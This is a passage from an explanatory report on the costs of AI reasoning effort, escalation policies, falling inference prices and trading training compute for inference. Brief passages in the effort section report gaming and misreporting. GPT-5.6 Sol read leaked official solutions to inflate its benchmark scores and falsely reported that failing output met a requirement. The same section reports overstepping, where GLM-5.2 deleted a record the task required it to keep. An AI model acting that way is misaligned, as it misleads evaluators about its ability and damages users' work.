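The evidence on cost is stronger. Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, where extra effort couldn't improve the result. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. The increase came partly from longer reasoning in each step and partly from more requests to the model, which rose from 14.7 to 28.4 per task. With each request, the model had to process the growing history again. In effect, a higher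 setting increased the amount of computation even when the task didn't need it.

The pattern held on DeepSWE, where the average cost of such tasks rose with each increase in effort for all five models. By design, these figures exclude tasks that were solved only at higher effort, so they measure the waste on easy tasks, not whether high effort is worth its price overall.

Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money either. On easy tasks from one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, because without planning ahead it made 21.5 requests per task instead of 5.4.

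### What the extra effort went into

In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history can contain the official solution. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high. Its accuracy rose from 61.4% to 77.3% between those settings. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both settings. With only 44 tasks, these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that much of Sol's apparent gain came from finding the official solution.

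The agents also checked their work more at higher effort. Claude Sonnet 5 labeled each action by type in records of the agents' steps, including its own. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude passed at both its lowest and highest settings, the average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both, the number rose from 4.3 to 5.5. All eight models showed the same pattern on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro.

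The comparison included only tasks where the result stayed the same, so it shows only that extra checking can be redundant. Checks can also miss important errors. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at its highest setting that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the official test. It had passed at low effort. In another task, GLM-5.2 checked its work more at maximum effort but also rewrote a project's history, deleting a record that the task required it to keep.

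A user who sees only a successful result can't tell whether less effort would have been enough. Economists call services like this credence goods, because the buyer can't judge how much was necessary even afterward, as with some car repairs. Sun and colleagues argue that AI companies should make reasoning charges verifiable and specify what each setting controls.

### Starting low and escalating

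If a reliable check is available, a user doesn't have to choose an effort level in advance. Sun and colleagues tested a policy of running the task at the lowest effort, checking the result, and starting again at the highest effort only if the check fails.

Suppose low effort costs $1 per task, high effort costs $4, and low effort solves 60% of tasks. The policy then costs $1 plus 40% of $4, or $2.60 on average, which is 35% less than always using high effort. In general, if low effort costs c and high effort costs C, and low effort solves a share q of tasks, then

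average cost = c + (1 − q) × C.

This is less than C whenever q is greater than c/C. In practice q has to be somewhat higher, because the tasks that fail at low effort tend to be the ones that use the most tokens at high effort.

Compared with always using the highest setting, the median saving across models was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, the policy was cheaper for four models and more expensive for the other four. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate by 5.6 points and cut its cost by 17.4%, but increased DeepSeek V4 Flash's cost by 88%.

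The policy matched or beat the highest setting's success rate for every model on every benchmark, but the scoring method guaranteed this. Sun and colleagues calculated the results from runs they already had and counted a task as solved if either the low-effort or the high-effort run succeeded, so the policy could never score lower than the high-effort run alone. The policy also gets a second attempt, which a single high-effort run doesn't.

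To separate the effect of the second attempt from that of the higher setting, they compared three policies on DeepSWE, each allowing one retry after a failure. Costs are averages per task. The "top" setting is extra high, except for GLM-5.2, which used "high" as its lower setting and "max" as its top one.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
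| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) |

Escalating was much better than retrying at low effort, so the second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain. Two attempts at the top setting solved the most tasks but cost more. For Sol, they added three points to the success rate and 59% to the cost.

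All these results assume a check that never makes mistakes. On AIME and GPQA the check was the answer key, which a real user doesn't have. Suppose low effort solves 60% of tasks, and high effort solves 95% of those and half of the rest. Always using high effort gives 77% accuracy, and escalating after a perfect check gives 80%. If the check passes 30% of wrong answers, those tasks never reach high effort, and accuracy drops to 74%. Escalating is more accurate here only if the check passes fewer than 15% of wrong answers. A good test suite or proof checker may be that reliable, but a model checking its own answer often won't be, as the experiments with small models checking their own math solutions showed.

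The user's time may also matter more than the bill. Sun and colleagues added the cost of waiting time, valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. This raised escalation's saving for GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench from 4.8% to 19.5%, because the policy generated fewer tokens overall. The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works.

### Letting the model choose

Without a check, a user could ask the model itself how much effort a task needs. Sun and colleagues gave each model the task description and told it to choose the lowest setting at which it expected to succeed. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. A short description may not reveal how hard a task is, since a simple request can lead to a difficult search through thousands of files.

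The possible savings from a better choice are large but hard to estimate. As an upper bound, the researchers calculated the results of using the cheapest setting that had succeeded on each task. For the agent tasks, this calculation picks the best of several single runs, so it counts lucky successes as predictable.

Choosing the effort before a task starts is also harder than adjusting it along the way, because reading the files and seeing a test fail provide much more information about the difficulty than the description does. Sun and colleagues suggest that future systems should change the effort during a task, but they didn't test such a system.

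### Training a policy to allocate the budget

A developer who handles many similar questions can instead train a separate program to set the budget for each. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program for majority voting. It sets the number of samples per question to 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, and is trained to get the highest average accuracy for a given average number of samples.

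They first generated 48 answers to each training question and measured how accurate a vote would be at every budget. They then assigned each sample a price, λ, and for each question chose the number of samples b that maximized

accuracy with b samples − λ × b.

In the following invented example, each sample has a price of two percentage points.

| Question | Accuracy with 1 sample | Accuracy with 8 samples | Best choice |
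|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 99% | 1 sample (96 against 83) |
| Medium | 55% | 85% | 8 samples (69 against 53) |
| Very hard | 5% | 3% | 1 sample (3 against −13) |

A higher penalty per sample leads to fewer samples, so the researchers could adjust it until the average matched their budget. They then trained a small classifier to predict how many samples a new question should get from easily computed features, such as its length, the numbers in it and the model's uncertainty on a single pass. The classifier gave most of the extra samples to questions of medium difficulty. Very hard questions got few, because voting rarely helps when the model's most common answer is wrong. Snell and colleagues had already reported that allocating compute by difficulty reduced the amount needed roughly fourfold.

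With an average budget of three samples, the trained policy raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on MATH to 57.5%, compared with 51.7% for a fixed number of samples. This comparison overstates the policy's advantage, because the fixed method had to use two samples (the next option was four) while the policy used 2.73 on average. A vote between two samples also can't improve on a single one, because any disagreement is a tie. Assigning budgets at random is a better baseline. It used 2.98 samples on average and reached 53.4%, so choosing budgets well added about four points.

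Zhai and colleagues used models that predate the current generation and only 200 questions per benchmark, with a fifth of the questions set aside for testing. Their method also needs training questions with known answers, similar to those the system will later receive, although the policy doesn't need to check answers once it is in use. A developer could use the same approach for effort settings by measuring accuracy and cost at each one, but would have to repeat the measurements if the model or the type of question changed.

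## What each gain in accuracy costs

Zhai and colleagues had to set a price per sample before their program could calculate how many samples to give each question. Setting a price per token likewise shows what each further gain on an accuracy curve costs.

The model in the earlier example is right 40% of the time with 1,000 tokens and gains ten percentage points with every tenfold increase in tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the gains cost the following amounts.

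| Gain in accuracy | Extra tokens per question | Extra cost per question | Cost per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 9,000 | $0.09 | $0.90 |
| 50% to 60% | 90,000 | $0.90 | $9 |
| 60% to 70% | 900,000 | $9 | $90 |

Ten percentage points mean one more correct answer for every ten questions, so each figure in the last column is ten times the number of extra tokens per question. The third gain of ten points takes 100 times as many extra tokens as the first. Gaining one more point takes 26% more tokens than the model was already using.

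The line can't stay straight at either end, because it would reach 0% accuracy at a tenth of a token and pass 100% at a billion tokens. At very small budgets, accuracy levels off at what the model achieves by answering immediately or guessing. Near 100%, only the hardest problems remain unsolved.

Because of the bend, the last gains take far more tokens. Suppose the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) grow in proportion to tokens^0.174. This gives an S-shaped curve whose slope at 50% accuracy matches that of the straight line. Going from 50% to 60% then takes about 10 times as many tokens, from 70% to 80% takes 22 times, from 80% to 90% takes 107 times, and from 90% to 99% takes about a million times. The curve is symmetrical, so going from 10% to 20% also takes 107 times as many tokens.

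### Ord's argument about logarithmic charts

In a January 2025 Forethought article, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that these charts make results look better than they are. Most readers know logarithmic axes from charts of exponential growth, such as the number of transistors on a chip over the years, where the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line represents exponential growth. In charts of inference scaling, the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so a straight line conceals exponential growth in the compute required.

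Ord regards a need for exponentially more compute as the mark of brute force, or the repeated use of the most basic approach. Computer scientists often take it as a sign that a problem is intractable. Ord doesn't conclude that o1 used brute force, since refined methods can also need exponentially more compute, but he thinks OpenAI's chart couldn't settle the question. When Brown and colleagues plotted plain repeated sampling on the same kind of axis, their curves also looked straight through most of their rise. Ord guessed that o1 did better than this because OpenAI had spent so long developing it, but he had no data on how much better.

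He also objected to how people compared o1 and o3 on ARC-AGI. The low-compute o3 run used more than ten times as much compute as the lowest-compute version of o1, and the high-compute run used more than 1,000 times as much. Nobody had tested the two models with the same amount of compute, so much of the apparent improvement could have come from using more of it.

Ord considers a steeper slope or a higher ceiling good progress. Moving the whole curve to the left only reduces the compute needed for each score by a constant factor, which he finds less impressive when that compute grows exponentially. His example of a better slope is alpha–beta pruning, which lets programs that search through possible moves in board games skip those that can't affect the decision. At best, it halves the exponent. With 30 possible moves per turn, a search six moves deep covers 30⁶, or 729 million, positions without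 pruning and about 30³, or 27,000, with it.

The difference is large on the invented line too, where 70% accuracy takes a million tokens and 90% takes 100 million. Shifting the line left tenfold reduces these to 100,000 and 10 million. Doubling its slope above 40% accuracy reduces them to about 32,000 and 320,000. Ord gives a real example of a steeper slope, from a 2024 chart by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The chart shows that people's scores on machine-learning research tasks rose faster with extra time than any model's.

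### Ord's forecast and what happened

By Ord's figures, o3's larger run cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. To estimate how long this gap would last, he combined two trends. Better algorithms were reducing the compute needed for a given result about threefold per year, and the price of compute was falling about 1.4-fold per year, so costs should fall about fourfold per year. At that rate, they would fall by a factor of 1,024 in five years, roughly enough to close the gap. His best guess was that AI would beat o3's score at human-level cost in less than six years.

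The cost of matching o3's score fell below what Ord's untrained person charged in at most 19 months. The DeepSeek model of July 2026 beat that score at two cents per task, 1/150 of the person's price. From Ord's figure of $3,000 per task, the cost fell by a factor of 150,000, while a fourfold yearly decline would have cut it by a factor of 9 over the same period. Part of the fall may reflect training on ARC-like puzzles, so other benchmarks are worth checking.

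In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks of math, science and games. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question. The price fell 725-fold, whereas at Ord's rate it would have fallen 8-fold. Across all five benchmarks, the price of a given score fell 13-fold per year.

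Ord's assumed rate was therefore much too low. He had based most of it on progress in training, and had warned that inference might improve at a different speed. The actual rate also weakens his objection to curves that only move left. A single constant factor doesn't help much against exponential costs, but a factor of 13 every year compounds exponentially too. On the invented line, it would add about 11 points of accuracy per year at the same spending, as long as the line stayed straight.

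Ord later argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models use longer outputs, and that this creates a lasting burden of inference costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, and that the data on reinforcement learning are limited.

An expensive answer can also be worth buying today. Extra reasoning pays for itself if

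value of a correct answer × gain in accuracy > extra cost.

On the invented line, raising accuracy from 60% to 70% costs $9 per question, or $90 per additional correct answer, so it's worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than $90. Fixing a serious software bug may be worth that much, but solving an ARC puzzle that a person can solve for $3 is not. For a math problem that nobody has solved, there is no cheap human alternative to compare with.

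Benjamin Dichter describes both kinds of purchase in CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from August 2026. For programming with agents, he chose models almost entirely for their capability, because he felt better work justified the price. He also needed a model to read about 10,000 scientific papers and judge whether each had reused certain datasets. The job cost a little over $100 in August. At March prices, the same capability would have cost several thousand dollars, and he could have afforded to check only a sample.

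### Agents that reread their history

The calculations so far include only output tokens. For an agent, which calls a model many times in the course of a task, input can cost much more. Each call usually includes everything that has happened so far, so if each adds t tokens, the first call reads t tokens, the second 2t and the nth n × t. Over n calls, the total is

t × (1 + 2 + … + n) = t × n(n + 1)/2 ≈ t × n²/2.

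Doubling the number of calls therefore roughly quadruples the input. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk, says that an agent task can take 20 to 100 turns. In the following example, each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The model writes 500 of them, and the rest are tool results and other text. Input costs $2 per million tokens and output $10.

| Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Input cost | Output cost |
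|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 420,000 | 10,000 | $0.84 | $0.10 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | 50,000 | $20.20 | $0.50 |

Making five times as many calls costs 22 times as much, although the model writes only five times as much text. This helps explain why high effort was so expensive for agents in Sun and colleagues' tests. GPT-5.6 Sol made almost twice as many requests per easy task at extra-high effort as at low. That would almost quadruple the input if each request added the same amount of text.

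Providers often discount text they have recently processed, a practice called caching. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, input for the 100 calls drops from $20.20 to $2.38, but the cost still grows with the square of the number of calls. Condensing the history slows this growth. If the software keeps the history to at most 50,000 tokens, each call adds no more than 50,000 input tokens, so the total grows at most in proportion to the number of calls. However, the summary may leave out something the agent needs later.

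The price difference between input and output tokens can also affect how best to organize the work. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) calculates which size of group gives the best accuracy for a fixed budget when reasoners read a shared context. Cheaper input generally favored larger groups, since their members read more of each other's text. But on one combination of model and benchmark, a single reasoner was best at every price ratio.

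### Listed prices and actual bills

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that input prices ranged from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens across models. A newer model can be much cheaper than the one it replaced. In September 2026, OpenAI still charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, but $8 for o3, according to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026).

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill, because some models write far more than others. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the listed prices of eight reasoning models with what they cost to run. In the first version, from March, the model with the lower listed price cost more in 21.8% of 252 pairwise comparisons across nine sets of tasks. In a revised version from May, which covered twelve sets, including agent tasks, this happened in 32% of comparisons. Choosing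 between two models at random would be wrong half the time, so the listed price is informative but far from reliable.

The following figures come from one AIME problem in the March version, which both models solved by a similar method.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Tokens in the visible answer | 562 | 586 |
| Price per million output tokens | $14 | $3 |
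| Cost of output | $0.014 | $0.037 |

Gemini's tokens cost about a fifth as much, but it used twelve times as many. Across all nine sets of tasks, Gemini cost $643 to run and GPT-5.2 cost $527. To test whether thinking tokens caused the reversals, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill as if those tokens were free. The average number of reversals per set of tasks fell from 6.1 to 1.8, out of 28 pairs of models. The revised version of the paper identifies the number of turns as another major cause, with some models taking ten times as many as others on the same task.

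Bills are also hard to predict for a single model. When the researchers repeated the same question, the number of thinking tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7. A buyer who runs thousands of questions can budget from the average, but the bill for one large task could be far from it.

The study compares total cost, not cost per correct answer, so a model with a higher bill could still be better value. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) also notes that switching models can change the provider, architecture, token price and reasoning mode. The reversals therefore show what a buyer would pay, but they don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Comparing effort settings within one model isolates that effect better. Sun and colleagues made this comparison and found up to a 42-fold difference in cost on tasks the model solved at every setting.

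Open models can lose some of their price advantage by using more tokens. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models were an exception, with very short chains of thought.

### Paying more to wait less

The method that uses the fewest tokens isn't always the fastest. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared one long chain of thought with a majority vote among answers generated in parallel. Both methods were tested on MATH-500 with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model. To reach about 83% accuracy, the long chain needed roughly 2,500 tokens and voting needed roughly 22,000, but voting was 1.6 times as fast.

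Each time a chip reads the model's parameters, it can use them for several answers at once, so parallel generation produced tokens 16 times as fast in this experiment. Going from 1 to 16 parallel answers raised accuracy by almost ten points and added hardly any delay. With 64 answers, accuracy rose only slightly further and the delay began to grow, because the chip also had to store and read each answer's context.

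Generating answers in parallel adds little cost only if the chip has spare capacity. Wang and colleagues studied small batches, as on a device that serves one person. A busy provider, however, can use that capacity for other customers' requests. A customer who pays by the token would pay about nine times as much for output to get the answer 1.6 times as fast.

Spare capacity also greatly affects providers' costs. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites a study of identical Nvidia H100 chips in which a million output tokens cost between $0.21 and $15.25, depending on utilization and the rate of requests.

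A different technique, speculative decoding, speeds up a single chain of thought. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This made the reasoning model QwQ-32B up to 1.64 times as fast with no loss of accuracy. By combining drafting with parallel answers, Wang and colleagues got s1.1-32B to 82.3% on MATH-500 within a minute. QwQ benefited more from drafting, while Llama-3.1-8B, which has no training in long reasoning, benefited more from parallel answers.

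### How fast the price of a fixed score falls

Estimates of how much prices fall each year range from less than twofold to 900-fold, largely because they measure different things. Some track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, including those by Roodman and Bye, by Dichter for CatalystNeuro, and in Adamczewski's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). Others estimate a price index for all the models on sale. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) and Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) do this with hedonic regression, which estimates how price depends on a product's features and then follows the price of a fixed set of features.

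| Source | What it measures | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski | Cheapest price per token for a given score | 9- to 900-fold per year |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest cost per question for a given score | 13-fold per year |
| CatalystNeuro | Cheapest cost per task for a given score on a broad index | 56-fold in under six months |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Price per token, adjusted for capability, speed and other features | 3.4-fold per year |
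| Zhu | Price per token, adjusted for quality | 1.7-fold per year |

Most of the decline in price comes from new models. Suppose one model costs $10 and a competitor releases an equally good one for $1. The lowest price falls by 90% and the average by 45%, even if the first model still costs $10. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found that prices of models already on sale fell by only 14% per year. When it weighted models by use, those prices rose by about 11%, because two popular models had started with promotional prices. Customers therefore have to switch models to get most of the savings. Some existing models do get much cheaper. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in summer 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

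Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score falls more slowly as the score ages, from an initial rate of 75-fold per year to 4.7-fold per year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. CatalystNeuro's 56-fold fall, from $1.22 to $0.022 per task, happened between February and August 2026, so it is risky to assume that the same level of performance will keep getting cheaper that quickly. Adamczewski also warned that the fastest declines in his data were recent and might not last.

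In Roodman and Bye's data, prices also fell faster for math (16- to 19-fold per year) than for game-based puzzles (7- to 10-fold).

Competition and improved technology both lower prices, and their effects are hard to separate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate for open models in which hardware contributed a factor of about 1.3 per year and better algorithms about 3. Multiplied together, these give roughly the fourfold decline that Ord assumed. The algorithm estimate is considerably uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond.

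Zhu's estimate of the price decline depends heavily on how quality is measured. Zhu left out six of the capability scale's reference points because models might have seen the answers in training. This hardly changed the ranking of models, but it removed much or all of the estimated price decline under two ways of handling measurement error. Zhu also found that the data don't establish any quality-adjusted decline per completed task. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the rapid fall that Roodman and Bye found, since they looked for the cheapest way to get a given score, and many customers buy something more expensive.

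Total spending can therefore rise even as prices fall. The business school IMD observes that last year's capability becomes cheap while the newest stays expensive. Its example is Uber, which used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a programming agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per person per month.

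## Extra inference in place of a larger model

A customer who wants better answers can pay for more reasoning from the same model or switch to a larger one. Developers face a similar choice before they train a model. Because training is a one-time cost, the cheaper option depends on how many extra tokens a small model needs to match a larger one and on how many questions people will ask.

### Early exchange rates

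An early measurement of this trade-off comes from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs by having them play against themselves, then varied how far they could search before each move. On a 9 by 9 board, ten times as much training let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation during the game. The nearly even trade surprised Jones, who explained it by noting that a search during play only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare the program for all of them.

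In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how large such trades could be with different techniques. The table shows their estimates as given in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, converted from powers of ten.

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Matching change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
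| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Searching ahead in games | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Removing parameters after training | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16-fold | 5-fold |

As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected a tenfold cut in either training or inference compute to require somewhat more than a tenfold increase in the other. Repeated sampling, when checking the answers takes little compute, works over a much wider range than the other techniques, but each tenfold cut in training compute requires about 100 times as much inference. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord reads the same evidence as showing that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text.

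### A small model against one 14 times larger

In 2024, Snell and colleagues tested the trade-off on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, using Google's PaLM 2-S* model. Because the model was poor at correcting and checking its own work, they trained one version to revise wrong answers and another to score the steps of a solution.

The researchers measured difficulty by drawing 2,048 answers to each problem and sorting the problems into five equal groups by the share of correct answers, so "hard" meant hard for this model. A user without an answer key can't sort problems this way, so the researchers also tried sorting them by the average score the scoring model gave their answers, which worked almost as well. In both cases, they didn't count the compute used to generate the 2,048 answers.

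The best use of extra compute varied with difficulty. Spending the whole budget on successive revisions worked best on easy problems, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Searching step by step with the scoring model helped on fairly hard problems but lowered accuracy on easy ones at large budgets, apparently because the search favored solutions that the model mistakenly scored highly. No method helped much on the hardest fifth of problems.

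Snell and colleagues then used half of the problems to pick the best method for each difficulty group and the other half to test those choices. With 64 answers per problem, the chosen methods did better than generating 256 separate answers and selecting among them with the scorer, which is where the fourfold saving comes from.

They also compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and the same amount of training data. Training takes about 6N FLOPs per token for a model with N parameters, three times as much as inference, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation as processing the text. If the small model uses X FLOPs for training and Y for ordinary inference, the larger one uses 14X and 14Y. At equal total compute, the small model can therefore multiply its inference by a factor m, where

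X + m × Y = 14 × (X + Y), so m = 14 + 13 × X/Y.

X/Y is three times the ratio of training tokens to tokens generated in use. The researchers chose three levels of use, which give these values of m.

| Tokens generated per training token | Inference budget of the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times normal |
| 0.79 | 63 times normal |
| 22 | 16 times normal |

Training a smaller model saves compute that can be used for extra inference. This allows much more inference per question if the model is lightly used, but if it is heavily used, the extra comes almost entirely from the smaller model needing less compute per token. The results followed this pattern. Extra inference generally beat the larger model on easy and medium problems, and on some hard ones when use was light. The larger model did better on the hardest problems, and often when use was heavy.

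The comparison favored the small model because the larger one gave only a single answer, always choosing the most probable next token, with no revisions and no scorer. The larger model might have gained from these methods too, so the experiment doesn't show which model would be better if both used extra inference. The accuracy figures are also out of date, since reasoning models soon solved nearly all MATH problems on a single attempt. The finding that the benefit of extra inference depends on a problem's difficulty has held up better. If a model has almost no chance of finding a correct solution, a scorer usually has no correct answer to select, and revisions have little to improve.

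### One billion parameters against 405 billion

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared small Llama models with the largest Llama model, which has 405 billion parameters. The small models had large inference budgets and a process reward model to score their steps, while the largest wrote one chain of thought per problem.

| Model and method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
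|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, step scorer | 66.2% | 16.7% |
| 1 billion parameters, step scorer, budget of 512 | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| 3 billion parameters, step scorer | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| 405 billion parameters, one answer | 71.4% | 23.3% |

The smallest model beat the largest on MATH-500 by four questions out of 500, but on AIME it solved three of the 30 problems and the largest solved seven. The model with 3 billion parameters was ahead on both tests, although its lead on AIME was only two problems.

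Without the scorer, the smallest model solved 26.0% of the MATH-500 problems with one answer and 39.0% with majority voting. Replacing the vote with scored steps raised this to 66.2%, so the scorer accounted for about two-thirds of the total improvement over a single answer.

The scorer also added a substantial number of parameters. Liu and colleagues tested seven scorers with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. The strongest of those with 7 or 8 billion was built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model that solves 79.8% of MATH-500 with a single answer. That model beats the 405-billion-parameter Llama on this benchmark without any search. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a specialized scorer can guide a weak model than that a model with 1 billion parameters can replace one with 405 billion.

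Their compute figures also seem to leave out the scorer. They give 1.62 × 10²³ FLOPs for training the 3-billion-parameter system, which is exactly 6 × 3 billion × 9 trillion tokens, the compute used to train the Llama model alone. For inference, they give 3.07 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs for the small system and 4.25 × 10¹⁷ for the large model. If the small system's inference figure also excludes the scorer, adding a 7-billion-parameter scorer that reads every token once would raise it to about 10 × 10¹⁷, more than twice the large model's total.

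A scorer may also fail with a model it wasn't trained on. With Llama-3.1-8B, searches guided by some scorers did worse than majority voting. In one case, the scorer gave short responses high marks and led the search to a wrong answer. Larger models also gained less from the approach. The best method added 40 percentage points for the 1-billion-parameter Llama but only 8 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, which started at 83.8% and had much less room to improve.

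### Training a model with repeated sampling in mind

Both of these studies used existing models. A developer who expects users to sample a model many times could train a different one from the start. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) worked out which model that developer should train.

The trade-off between model size and extra inference involves three quantities: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the number of attempts k. Training takes about 6ND floating-point operations, and generating one token in each of k attempts takes about 2Nk. With a fixed amount of training compute, a developer can train a large model on little data or a small one on a lot. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study led to a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, but it counted only the compute used in training.

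Roberts and colleagues add the number of attempts to Chinchilla's formula for a model's error:

error ≈ E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

E is the error that remains however large the other quantities become. The other terms shrink as the model gets more parameters, more data or more attempts, and the researchers estimate all the constants from experiments. With a training budget C and a sampling budget S, the developer can afford D = C/(6N) training tokens and k = S/(2N) attempts. Substituting these gives

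error ≈ E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β + G × (2N/S)^γ.

A larger N reduces the second term but increases the last two. Chinchilla's version lacks the final term, which grows with N because each attempt needs more compute when the model has more parameters. The best model is therefore smaller than under Chinchilla's rule, and the developer uses the freed training compute to train on more data. Researchers call this overtraining. Under a second version of the theory, which predicts coverage directly from a distribution of problem difficulties, the best model was even more overtrained.

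To test this, the researchers trained 21 small models on far more data than usual and compared them with existing ones at equal training and sampling budgets. For five of their eight tasks, the table shows the best overtrained model and the best model that followed Chinchilla's approach, with parameter counts in parentheses.

| Task | Overtrained | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
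| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge questions | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| Easy school science (ARC-Easy) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

On the first task, the budgets imply that the small model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, and made 27 attempts. The larger model was trained on about 9 billion tokens, or 21 per parameter, and had enough compute left for only two attempts.

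These percentages are coverage, so a user without a reliable verifier wouldn't get the full benefit of the small model's 27 tries. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters. The tasks had to be simple enough for them, but the scores in the last two rows are still close to zero. The researchers also extended their forecasts to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOPs, almost 400,000 times the training budget in the table. Until someone runs the larger tests they plan, the direction of the recommendation is more credible than its size.

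The case for overtraining was weaker after the models were trained further on the tasks themselves, but it still held. On SciQ, the best overtrained model scored 66.8% after this training, compared with 57.6% for the best Chinchilla-style model. The recommended amount of overtraining fell, which may be because overtrained models are harder to adapt, as earlier research had found.

Developers already train small models far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter, and Google trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 8 trillion, or about 890. In an August 2026 analysis for MIRI, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla found that the typical model's size relative to what Chinchilla's rule recommends was halving about every 15 months. Smaller models cost less per answer, which is enough reason to train them this way even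 if nobody samples them repeatedly.

### More training at every token budget

Ruiloba Portilla also grouped existing models by training compute and the number of inference tokens they used, then averaged the best scores in each group. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, so training compute still mattered even when models used more tokens.

Training compute and inference tokens can replace each other within limits. On a chart with one on each axis, the combinations that reach a given score form roughly an L-shape. Near the corner, a developer can use less of one by using more of the other. Along either arm, adding more of one barely reduces the need for the other. Epoch AI similarly estimates that the useful range often spans a few orders of magnitude.

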